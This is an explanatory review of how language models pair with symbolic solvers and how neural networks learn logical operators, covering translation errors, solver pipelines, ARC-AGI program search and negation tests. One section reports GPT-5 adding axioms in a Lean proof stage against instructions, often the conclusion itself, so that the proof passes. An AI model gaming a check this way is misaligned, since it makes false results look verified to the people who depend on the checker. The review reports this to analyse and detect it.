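*Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared four formal languages across seven models and found that the choice of language also affected accuracy. When He and Wang asked GPT-4o for programs without giving an example, it made far more syntax errors in Prolog, a language designed for logic, than in Python. They attribute this to the much larger amount of Python in its training data. A model can also choose the solver to suit the problem. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the expected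 solver more than 98% of the time, and the best version of the system scored 92.1% on a mixture of problem types.

### How accuracy depends on translation

A simple formula separates the sources of success:

accuracy = t·s + (1 − t)·g

Accuracy is ts + (1 − t)g, where t is the chance that the translation is correct, s is the chance that the solver then gives the right answer, and g is the chance of a right answer from a wrong translation. With t = 0.90, s = 1 and g = 0.05, accuracy is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.905. The solver in this example is already perfect, so a better one would not raise accuracy.

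The value of g, the chance that a wrong translation still gives the right answer, depends mainly on the form of the answer. A wrong translation will almost never produce a complete, correct puzzle grid, but it can easily produce the right "yes" or "no". If g is 0.5, a model that translates only 81% of problems correctly still gets 90.5% of the answers right. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known weakness of judging translations by their answers, which most work in the field does. Anyone who needs the formulas themselves, for example to verify a design, should check a sample by hand.

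In practice, s can be well below 1. He and Wang had GPT-4o translate zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in each house and which pet, drink and so on they have. A puzzle with six houses and six features has (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. When GPT-4o translated the puzzles into Prolog, accuracy was 75% for five houses and three features but zero for five houses and four features. An extra feature makes the translation only slightly longer, so the search probably became too slow. With Python and a constraint solver, GPT-4o still solved 62.5% of the puzzles of that size.

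A model can also make mistakes when it copies a solver's correct result into its answer. In *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a small language model sent zebra puzzles to the solver Z3 and then wrote out the solution. In two runs of 1,000 puzzles each, it miscopied a correct solution 91 and 66 times, though a few lines of ordinary code could do this step without error.

The formula also gives the point at which a pipeline becomes worthwhile. If the model gets a share d of the problems right by direct reasoning, the pipeline does better when

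t > (d − g) / (s − g)

With s = 1 and g = 0.05, a model that is right 95% of the time on its own has to translate at least 94.7% of problems correctly to do as well with a solver. A model that is right half the time has to translate only 47.4% correctly. This is why solvers helped GPT-4 on so many datasets and why they help stronger models less, unless those models also translate better.

### How translations fail

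Syntax errors are the easiest failures to notice because the solver stops. Olausson and colleagues found them in 38% of the formulas from StarCoder+ (15.5 billion weights), 24% of those from GPT-3.5 and 13% of those from GPT-4. The most common error was using the same symbol as a property, as in Summer(July4), and as a thing, as in Loves(Alex, Summer). Some errors do not stop the solver. In an example from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and the solver treats them as unrelated.

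Returning the error message to the model repairs many syntax errors but does little to correct errors in meaning. On FOLIO, this step raised the proportion of executable translations from 66.7% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5, but accuracy on the executable translations rose only from 61.8% to 64.3%.

Missing premises are harder to notice. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book "Walden". A reader concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but the solver returns "uncertain" because no formula states that Harry is a person. EntailmentBank, a set of questions about everyday science, depends heavily on such background knowledge. He and Wang report that GPT-4o scored 81.8% on it by reasoning directly and 27.4% by writing Prolog.

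The worst translation error is a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4 once mixed up "below" and "above" and wrote a constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order. The solver could not detect the error. Other translations are accurate but leave out information that a later question needs. Brunello and colleagues discuss the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator can write it with a single property, PassedSomeExam(x), but that property cannot express which exam a student passed.

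Newer models still make such mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove or refute each conclusion. Lean checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms match the English premises. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. The models often answered "uncertain" when they found no proof, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that they systematically distorted the translation to get one.

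Splitting the work into two stages, first translation and then proof, lowered the share of correct "true" and "false" answers to between 70% and 91%. In the proof stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, despite instructions not to change the translation. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion it had to prove.

One problem required the unstated assumption that whoever won at an event's venue won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, but when it could not finish the proof, it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 made its error during translation, by writing the premise as if it stated the conclusion. A program can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage. That comparison misses DeepSeek-R1's error, which was there before the proof stage, so only someone who reads the English premise alongside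 the formula can find it.

### Rejecting translations that cannot be right

Some wrong translations reveal themselves when the solver runs them. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, use the fact that a multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer. Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a plan in English that lists the variables and constraints. It does this up to 20 times, with some randomness.
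2. It turns each plan into a program, with up to two rounds of repair for syntax errors.
3. The solver tests every answer option. The system discards a program if no option fits or if several do.
4. The remaining programs vote.

On AR-LSAT, GPT-4 scored 36.4% with a single program and no plan, and 41.8% with a plan. Generating twenty programs raised the score only to 45.1%, but discarding the faulty ones raised it to 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the check for faulty programs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The check can't detect a wrong program that happens to leave exactly one option. It would work for Sudoku, which has one solution, but it doesn't apply to problems that may have several solutions or none.

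With GPT-4o and 20 programs, the method used about 125,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. A vote over 20 direct attempts used about 40,000, but its answer was correct only 38.4% of the time.

Extra rounds of repair can lower accuracy. In a test with a single program per question, two rounds raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.1% to 45.7%, but a third lowered it to 36.5%, even though slightly more programs ran. A model that keeps changing a program until it runs may also change what the program means.

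### When direct reasoning does as well

Stronger models gain less from the solver. Ni and colleagues compared a single direct attempt with their method, using ten programs per question on AR-LSAT:

| Model | Direct reasoning | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The comparison favors the solver, since ten attempts usually beat one, but Kimi-K2.5 did just as well without the solver. There was also almost no room for improvement. Of the 230 questions, Ni and colleagues found eight with wrong answers in the answer key and one that did not match its text, so a perfect reasoner would score only about 96%.

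Whether translation helps depends more on how much search a problem requires than on how long its text is. In He and Wang's experiments, GPT-4o scored 94.6% on GSM8K by reasoning directly and 87.7% by writing Python. On zebra puzzles, it scored 28.2% directly and 71.7% with Python and a solver. The 71.7% score depended on one worked example in the prompt that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence. Without the example, GPT-4o scored 38.1%, because it tended to write its own solving procedure instead of stating the constraints.

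This pattern still held in November 2026. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), language models without tools mostly solved more than 90% of small zebra puzzles but did far worse on large ones. An existing pipeline called Logic.py was less accurate on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the puzzles grew. Most of these tests limited the models to 4,096 tokens per call, which may have cut off direct reasoning on the larger puzzles.

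The best current models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones could. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* tested three leading models in April 2026 on Sudoku-Extreme, Snowflake Sudoku and mazes, and none of them solved a single puzzle. In the same paper's October tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, in under a minute. Sudoku-Extreme was still difficult: Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of 50 puzzles, and the other two ended in an error on 6 and 11, after up to 52 minutes. For many such puzzles, it is better to have the model write the rules for a solver once.

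### A small network that guides a program search

ARC-AGI puzzles have no text to translate, but a system can search for a program that turns each example input grid into its output grid. Trying every program takes too long, so in *NSA*, Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda (2026) trained a transformer with 25.3 million weights to suggest where to search.

Their programs consist of up to three operations, such as mirroring a grid, recolouring an object or connecting two objects with a line. They added 15 operations to an existing language of 12, which gives 27³ = 19,683 sequences of three, before choosing each operation's objects and settings. The transformer reads the example grids and ranks the operations for each step, and the search tries only the highest-ranked ones. If it kept five per step, for example, 125 sequences would remain. The search will miss the solution if a necessary operation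 is not among those it tries.

ARC-AGI has only 400 training tasks, too few to train the transformer. Batorski and colleagues therefore applied random programs to real input grids, which gave them 31,125 new tasks whose programs they already knew. For each test task, they made another 2,500 from its own input grids and trained the network further on those. Every version had 30 minutes per task and gave one answer:

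| Version | Training tasks solved, of 400 | Evaluation tasks solved, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 12 operations, no network | 50 | 9 |
| All 27 operations, no network | 6 | 22 |
| All 27 operations, network | 48 | 63 |
| All 27 operations, network with further training on each task | 78 | 75 |

Adding operations let the language express more rules but made the search harder, and on the training tasks the harder search clearly outweighed the benefit. The network more than made up for this on the evaluation tasks, raising the number solved with the same language from 22 to 75. The best earlier system of a similar kind solved 59.

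A score of 75 out of 400 is still only 19%. HRM and TRM scored more than twice that on the first version of ARC-AGI, though with two attempts per grid, and by 2024 a system based on a language model had solved 227 of the 400 tasks, with much more computation. The search also cannot find a rule that the 27 operations cannot express, however well it is guided. For someone with a different formal task, the way Batorski and colleagues made their training data may be more useful than the score. When programs are hard to find but easy to run, running random ones produces as many solved examples as the network needs, although real problems may follow different patterns.

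## Checking whether a network has learned what the logical operators mean

A solver treats "not" the same way in every formula because a programmer defined it once. A network trained on examples may instead learn to handle ¬a and ¬(a ∧ b) separately. Ordinary test problems can't reveal this because they contain the same combinations of operators as the training set.

By a stricter standard, a network has learned the meaning of "not" only if it can apply it to any formula. Someone who knows that ¬ swaps true and false, and who knows the truth table of a ∨ b, can work out an unfamiliar formula such as ¬(a ∨ b). Apart from slips, they would also handle long formulas as well as short ones. They would not be confused if the two sides of an "or" were swapped, and they would notice if a "not" were removed. Researchers have tested networks on each of these abilities. Tree networks nearly pass the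 test on longer formulas, but several kinds of network fail on new combinations that involve "not".

### Formulas longer than those in training

Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, tested two tree networks on naming the logical relation between two formulas, the same task used a year later in the comparison with the LSTM described earlier. They trained the networks on 60,000 pairs with at most four operators per formula and tested them on pairs with up to 12. The simpler network, TreeRNN, combines the embeddings of two parts of a formula with one table of weights. The larger one, TreeRNTN, also multiplies the two embeddings with each other, which takes about eight times as many weights.

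On new pairs with up to four operators, TreeRNN scored above 98% and TreeRNTN above 99%. A network that added up the embeddings of the symbols got only 66.6% of its own training pairs right. Beyond four operators, the accuracy of both tree networks fell gradually, which suggests that they had learned a good approximation of the operators, with small errors that build up as formulas get longer. TreeRNTN's accuracy fell faster, and Bowman and colleagues suspect that this larger network had partly learned to interpret particular small trees instead of learning how to combine parts in general.

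They also tested whether a network can learn how the relations combine, for example that if p entails q and q entails r, then p entails r. They gave 80 names to sets of up to seven objects and trained networks on 3,200 statements about how two named sets are related. The test set had 2,960 other statements that followed from the training ones. The training statements were enough for a simple comparison layer to get 94.0% of the test set right and a larger one 99.6%, while always choosing the most common relation would have scored 53.8%.

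Their results on "not" in English-like sentences are harder to interpret. Each sentence combined a word such as "most", "all" or "no" with a noun and a verb, either of which could have a "not". Both tree networks scored above 99% on new sentences, but the network that adds up embeddings scored 93.9% even though it cannot distinguish a "not" on the noun from one on the verb. Most of the questions evidently did not depend on that distinction, so the tree networks' high scores are weak evidence that they had learned what "not" applies to.

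### Building in the definition of entailment

PossibleWorldNet, which Evans and colleagues designed for their entailment questions, has the definition of entailment built in. The network imitates a check of every row of the truth table:

1. It generates up to 256 "worlds". Each is a list of random numbers that takes the place of a row.
2. In each world, it computes an embedding for every variable from the world's numbers, using weights that belong to that variable. The embedding of a can therefore change from world to world, as its truth value changes from row to row.
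3. A tree network combines these embeddings into one for A and one for B.
4. A small layer compares the two and gives a verdict between 0 and 1. The verdict should be near 0 if A is true in this world and B is false.
5. The network multiplies the verdicts from all the worlds to get the probability that A entails B.

One verdict near 0 brings the product close to 0 and makes the answer "no", just as the single row in which Carol comes alone refuted an entailment in the dinner example. The network has to be almost certain in every world to answer "yes", because even 256 verdicts of 0.99 would give a product of only 0.08.

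PossibleWorldNet scored 98.6% on the easy test set, 96.7% on the hard one and 73.4% on the largest formulas. It beat TreeLSTM, the next-best network, by 14 to 23 points on these sets. It also correctly answered 96 of 100 examples based on logic textbooks. Its error fell steadily as the number of worlds grew, and it learned more from the same amount of data because extra worlds use the same weights. The design specifies how to combine the results from each world but not what ∧, ∨ or ¬ do, so the network had to learn the operators from yes-or-no answers.

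It is less clear whether the network uses its worlds as rows of a truth table. Evans and colleagues compared it with a program that checks randomly chosen rows. On the hard test set, the program found a counterexample in 75.9% of cases with 32 rows and in 97.2% with 256. The network scored a similar 96.7% with up to 256 worlds, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that it treats the random numbers as something like truth values.

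The comparison somewhat favors the network. If the 97.2% refers to questions that have a counterexample, the program would score about 98.6% overall, because it makes no mistakes when the answer is "yes". The truth tables in the hard set have only 184 rows on average, so checking every row would take little compute and give exact answers. A more direct test would compare the embeddings of a and ¬a in each world to see whether one always looks true when the other looks false.

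### Leaving out one combination of operators

Langedijk and colleagues tested new combinations directly. They trained networks on 800,000 formulas to write an assignment that makes a formula true. On its training formulas, the standard transformer matched the solver's answer 58% of the time and gave a correct answer 94% of the time. It did almost the same on new formulas (56% and 94%), so it had not simply memorised the solver's answers.

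They compared it with a transformer that uses tree positions and with two networks that read the formula with an LSTM or a graph network. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| How the network reads the formula | Familiar lengths | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary positions | 94.05% | 66.17% |
| Transformer, tree positions | 91.03% | 77.37% |
| LSTM | 89.66% | 74.72% |
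| Graph network | 86.98% | 72.30% |

The standard transformer did best on formulas of familiar lengths and worst on longer ones. Tree positions improved scores on longer formulas but lowered them by 3 points on familiar lengths.

An even simpler test, which anyone with a solver can run in minutes, exposed a bigger weakness. In the original data by Hahn and colleagues, the second part of an operator was on average about twice as long as the first. Langedijk and colleagues swapped the two parts throughout, which doesn't change when the formulas are true, because all the two-part operators in the data work the same in either order. The accuracy of a standard transformer trained on the original formulas fell from 94.5% to 56.6%, and with tree positions it fell from 93.7% to 68.5%. After training on formulas whose parts had been swapped at random, the standard transformer scored about 94.5% on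 both the original and the swapped formulas.

The main experiment used seven new training sets, each without one combination of operators. Two operators are new here: a ⊕ b is true when exactly one of its parts is true, and a ↔ b is true when both parts have the same value.

| Combination left out | Example | Share of original formulas | Standard transformer on the missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
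| "Not" applied to "and" | ¬(a ∧ b) | 41% | large drop |
| "Not" applied to "or" | ¬(a ∨ b) | 41% | large drop |
| "Not" applied to ⊕ | ¬(a ⊕ b) | 25% | large drop |
| "Not" applied to b | ¬b | 47% | little or no drop |
| "And" with a negated first part | ¬a ∧ b | 52% | little or no drop |
| "And" with ⊕ as a part | a ∧ (b ⊕ c) | 26% | little or no drop |
| ↔ with a negated part | a ↔ ¬b | 49% | little or no drop |

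The researchers rewrote formulas where they could instead of deleting them. For example, ¬(a ∨ b) became ¬a ∧ ¬b, which has the same truth table. The network's input still included "not" and "or" in other combinations, and the required answers were no harder than before.

They then tested the networks on 8,301 short formulas that put each combination in different settings. Some settings force a network to deal with the difficult part. In (¬(a ⊕ c)) ∨ (¬e ∧ e), for instance, the second half can never be true, so the network has to make the first half true. Networks trained on all combinations scored at least 97.5% on this test, while random guessing would score 26%.

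The standard transformer could apply "not" to a variable it had never seen negated, but it failed when "not" applied to an operator it had never seen negated. When the training data contained no negated "or", none of the four networks solved even ¬(a ∨ b), which is true only when both variables are false. The transformer with tree positions answered "a true, b false". On a formula of the same form with other variables, the graph network set one variable to true, and the LSTM set one to false but left the other unassigned.

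Results were mixed for the other two negated operators. Tree positions, the graph network and the LSTM all helped with "not and", and the LSTM did best with "not ⊕". Some of the success with "not and" may be luck, because three of the four assignments to a and b make ¬(a ∧ b) true, while only one makes ¬(a ∨ b) true. In the examples that Langedijk and colleagues list, the transformer with tree positions makes one variable true and the other false for all three simple negated formulas, which is correct for "not and" but wrong for the other two.

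One test of whether the networks were ignoring "not" was to remove it from each formula and compare the answers. The standard transformer was the most likely to give the same answer with and without "not", and the graph network and LSTM were the least likely. For example, when trained without "not and", the transformer answered ¬(e ∧ b) with "b true, e true", which is the answer to e ∧ b.

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that transformers fail to form a single representation of negation, and they doubt that this kind of training can produce one. Their experiments support the conclusion for small transformers trained from scratch, though each version may have had as few as two runs. Their doubt about the training is more speculative. The rule "not swaps true and false" fits the reduced training set, but so does "not swaps true and false, except before an or". More formulas of the same kind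 cannot rule out the exception, so what the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

Anyone who generates their own training data can easily fix this by including every direct combination of operators and operands. There are only 54, because the five operators have nine operand positions in total, and each position can hold a variable or any of the five operators. The original data lacked the double negation ¬¬a, so even the networks trained on all of it had never seen that combination.

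### Learning meaning from equations alone

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied a version of this claim mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Their learner never receives the value of an expression. It can only check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information a line of code such as `assert x == 3` provides.

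They prove that such a learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and queries whether each one has the same value as the expression in question. The position of the first match can serve as the expression's meaning because two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value. This could take an enormous number of queries, so the proof doesn't show whether a learner can succeed with few examples.

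When values can depend on context, learning may be impossible. Suppose a language contains a secret number M, which may be infinite, and programs that print whether n is less than M. A learner can ask about only finitely many values of n. If the answer is "true" every time, M may be infinite or just one more than the largest n it asked about. No learner could tell these two cases apart, even though the correct answers for larger n differ. But if n has a limit, a learner can find M quickly by halving the range with each question. The obstacle is therefore the infinite range of n rather than anything specific to neural networks.

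Formulas with variables can satisfy the condition for success if the meaning of a formula is its whole truth table, because a ∨ b then has the same meaning wherever it appears. A task that first assigns values, as in "let a be true", does not satisfy the condition, because the value of a depends on the assignment.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested the theory with real networks. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 86.8 million weights on equations between formulas made from true (T), false (F), "and", "or" and "not", such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). No equation had T or F alone on either side. After training, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its embeddings to judge whether two new formulas have the same value. The classifier scored 98.8%, or 100% in a version that could use the embeddings of all the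 symbols. With an untrained model, it scored 50%.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn the operators from examples, but the training set had 819.2 million equations. The result also depended on knowledge about the equals sign. Without equations of the form a = a, the classifier scored 50.5%. Adding them raised the score to 92.7%, and also including every equation with its sides swapped raised it to 98.8%. These added equations are like the transformed copies of Sudoku puzzles, because someone has to know that everything equals itself and that the sides of an equation can be swapped.

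When Wu and colleagues changed the language so that context could reverse a symbol's value, but kept the formulas otherwise the same, the score fell from 98.8% to 79.9%, as the theory would suggest.

They also trained a model that, like RoBERTa, fills in masked symbols. The simple classifier scored only 50.1% using this model's embeddings, but the model itself correctly evaluated 95.4% of new formulas. Failing to extract meaning from a network's embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the network has not learned that meaning.

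Ordinary text contains few explicit equations, but it may contain other clues to meaning. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a perfect language model could be used to work out which sentences entail which, if writers followed certain principles of communication, such as avoiding redundancy. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds that a similar test for entailment works better than chance on real models, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The paper concludes that the theory had not properly accounted for how much people repeat themselves.

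### An argument that training data can never be enough

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) claim in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that no amount of training data can teach a network to reason exactly, even about syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". Each statement has one of four forms: all X are Y, some X are Y, no X are Y, or some X are not Y. Of the 256 possible types of syllogism, 24 are valid. They call reasoning "symbolic-level" if it recognises every valid inference and produces a counterexample to every invalid one.

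They make one argument about language and two about pictures:

- **Competing answers.** From "all A are B" and "all B are C", it follows that all A are C and also that some A are C, assuming that there is at least one A. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next words, so "all" and "some" cannot both get 100%. Lamarr Institute's *Structure helps when data is powerless*, an earlier account of Dong's work, describes this as two associations that weaken each other.
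- **Ambiguous pictures.** Their main example, Euler Net, receives each premise as a picture of two coloured circles. "Some A are B" is true if the circles partly overlap or if either one contains the other, but a picture can show only one of these.
- **Conflicting goals.** A network that recognises objects learns to fill in missing parts, while a reasoner must not add anything to the premises. When Euler Net received two pictures with only a green circle in each, it concluded that the blue circle contained the red one.

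Euler Net scored 99.8% on its original test but 56.0% on randomly drawn circles. Dong and colleagues then repeatedly trained it on its own mistakes, mixed with nine times as many original examples, and accuracy peaked at 97.8% after 19 rounds. The improved network scored 76% on 14,000 syllogisms about real words that they had converted into pictures. It scored 100% on eight of the 24 valid types and between 50% and 83.3% on the others.

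These results reveal weaknesses in Euler Net, but the arguments do not apply to every way of learning from data. The competing answers are a problem only if the network has to choose one conclusion. If it instead receives the premises and a conclusion and answers "valid" or "invalid", as in the entailment questions above, it can accept both conclusions with high confidence. The ambiguous pictures are a problem with the input, because even a perfect reasoner would make mistakes if it received one overlapping pair of circles without knowing that the premise allowed other arrangements. A written premise such as "some A are B" does not have this problem.

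The claim about all data-driven learning is also false, because a learner could meet the definition of symbolic-level reasoning by memorisation. There are only 256 types of syllogism, so once a program had replaced the terms with X, Y and Z, the learner would need to memorise only the correct verdict for each type and a counterexample for each of the 232 invalid ones. It would not be an impressive reasoner, which is a reason to require more than correct answers on a finite list, but this does not prove that learning from data cannot work.

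*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (Dong, Liò and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs no training data, the Sphere Neural Network. It represents each term as a circle on the surface of a sphere, then moves and resizes the circles to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the conclusion. It judged all 256 types of syllogism correctly, taking 64 seconds on average for a valid one. But its designers supplied the rules for moving the circles, so its success reflects those rules more than learning. An ordinary program could do the same job almost instantly by checking every case, because three terms divide the world into eight regions, and there are only 256 possible combinations of empty and non-empty regions.

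*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), which also studies syllogistic logic, reaches the more limited conclusion that neural models can learn some types of inference well but struggle with others. It therefore uses a network to assist a symbolic prover, which guarantees that the result is correct.

### When perfect accuracy is enough

Dong and his co-authors point out that a network that gets all of 8,000 random test problems right could still be wrong on about 0.04% of such problems, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that its score is no guarantee of accuracy on problems of a different kind. In the paper on monkeys and grapes, an Euler Net scored 100% on pictures of a hidden grape that had to be in one of two jars. When the researchers varied the colour of the circles, its accuracy fell to 75.0%, and when they also varied the thickness, it fell to 53.6%. After training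 on the grape pictures, it scored only 6.25% on the classic syllogisms it had previously mastered.

GPT-5 was also tested on all 256 types of syllogism in four wordings. For each one, it decided whether the premises and conclusion could all be true together, and drew a diagram if they could. Depending on the wording, 98.0% to 100% of its decisions were correct, but only 90.2% to 93.4% of its answers had both a correct decision and a correct explanation. With long random symbols as terms, all 256 decisions were correct but 25 explanations were wrong.

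Dong and colleagues conclude that training cannot fix this because it stops once accuracy reaches 100%, but training doesn't always stop there. Langedijk and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and a developer can reward correct counterexamples as well as correct decisions. GPT-5's wrong explanations don't show that it guessed its decisions, since guessing 256 yes-or-no answers correctly in a row is practically impossible. They do show that it could not reliably demonstrate why it was right, which matters to anyone who needs to check its work.

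The answer format can also hide or exaggerate what a model has learned. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two small language models ten worked examples and then tested whether they could identify the words in an English sentence that a "not" applies to. One of them, Qwen3-4B, was right 76.0% of the time when it copied out the words, 69.8% when it put brackets around them, and 32.6% when it named only the last word. When it had to label every word with 0 or 1, it got no sentence completely right. All four formats require the same knowledge about "not", so a test using only one could be badly misleading.

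In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose examining what a model computes instead of how often it is right. They argue that a model is reliable outside its training data only if its calculation has the same structure as the true rule. For example, a standard network trained on x² approximates the curve with straight lines. The approximation can be very close within the training range, but its error keeps growing outside it.

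Logic is a more favorable case than x², because straight lines are enough. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a standard network can compute the operators exactly:

- ¬x = 1 − x
- x ∧ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x ∨ y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

If a network evaluates a formula along its tree and rounds each intermediate result to 0 or 1, "not" has two possible inputs, and "and" and "or" have four each. A network that gets these ten cases right will correctly evaluate every formula built from the three operators, however long, because each step starts from exact values. The tree networks that Bowman and colleagues tested pass on unrounded embeddings, so small errors can build up, and no such short list of checks can guarantee that their answers are correct.
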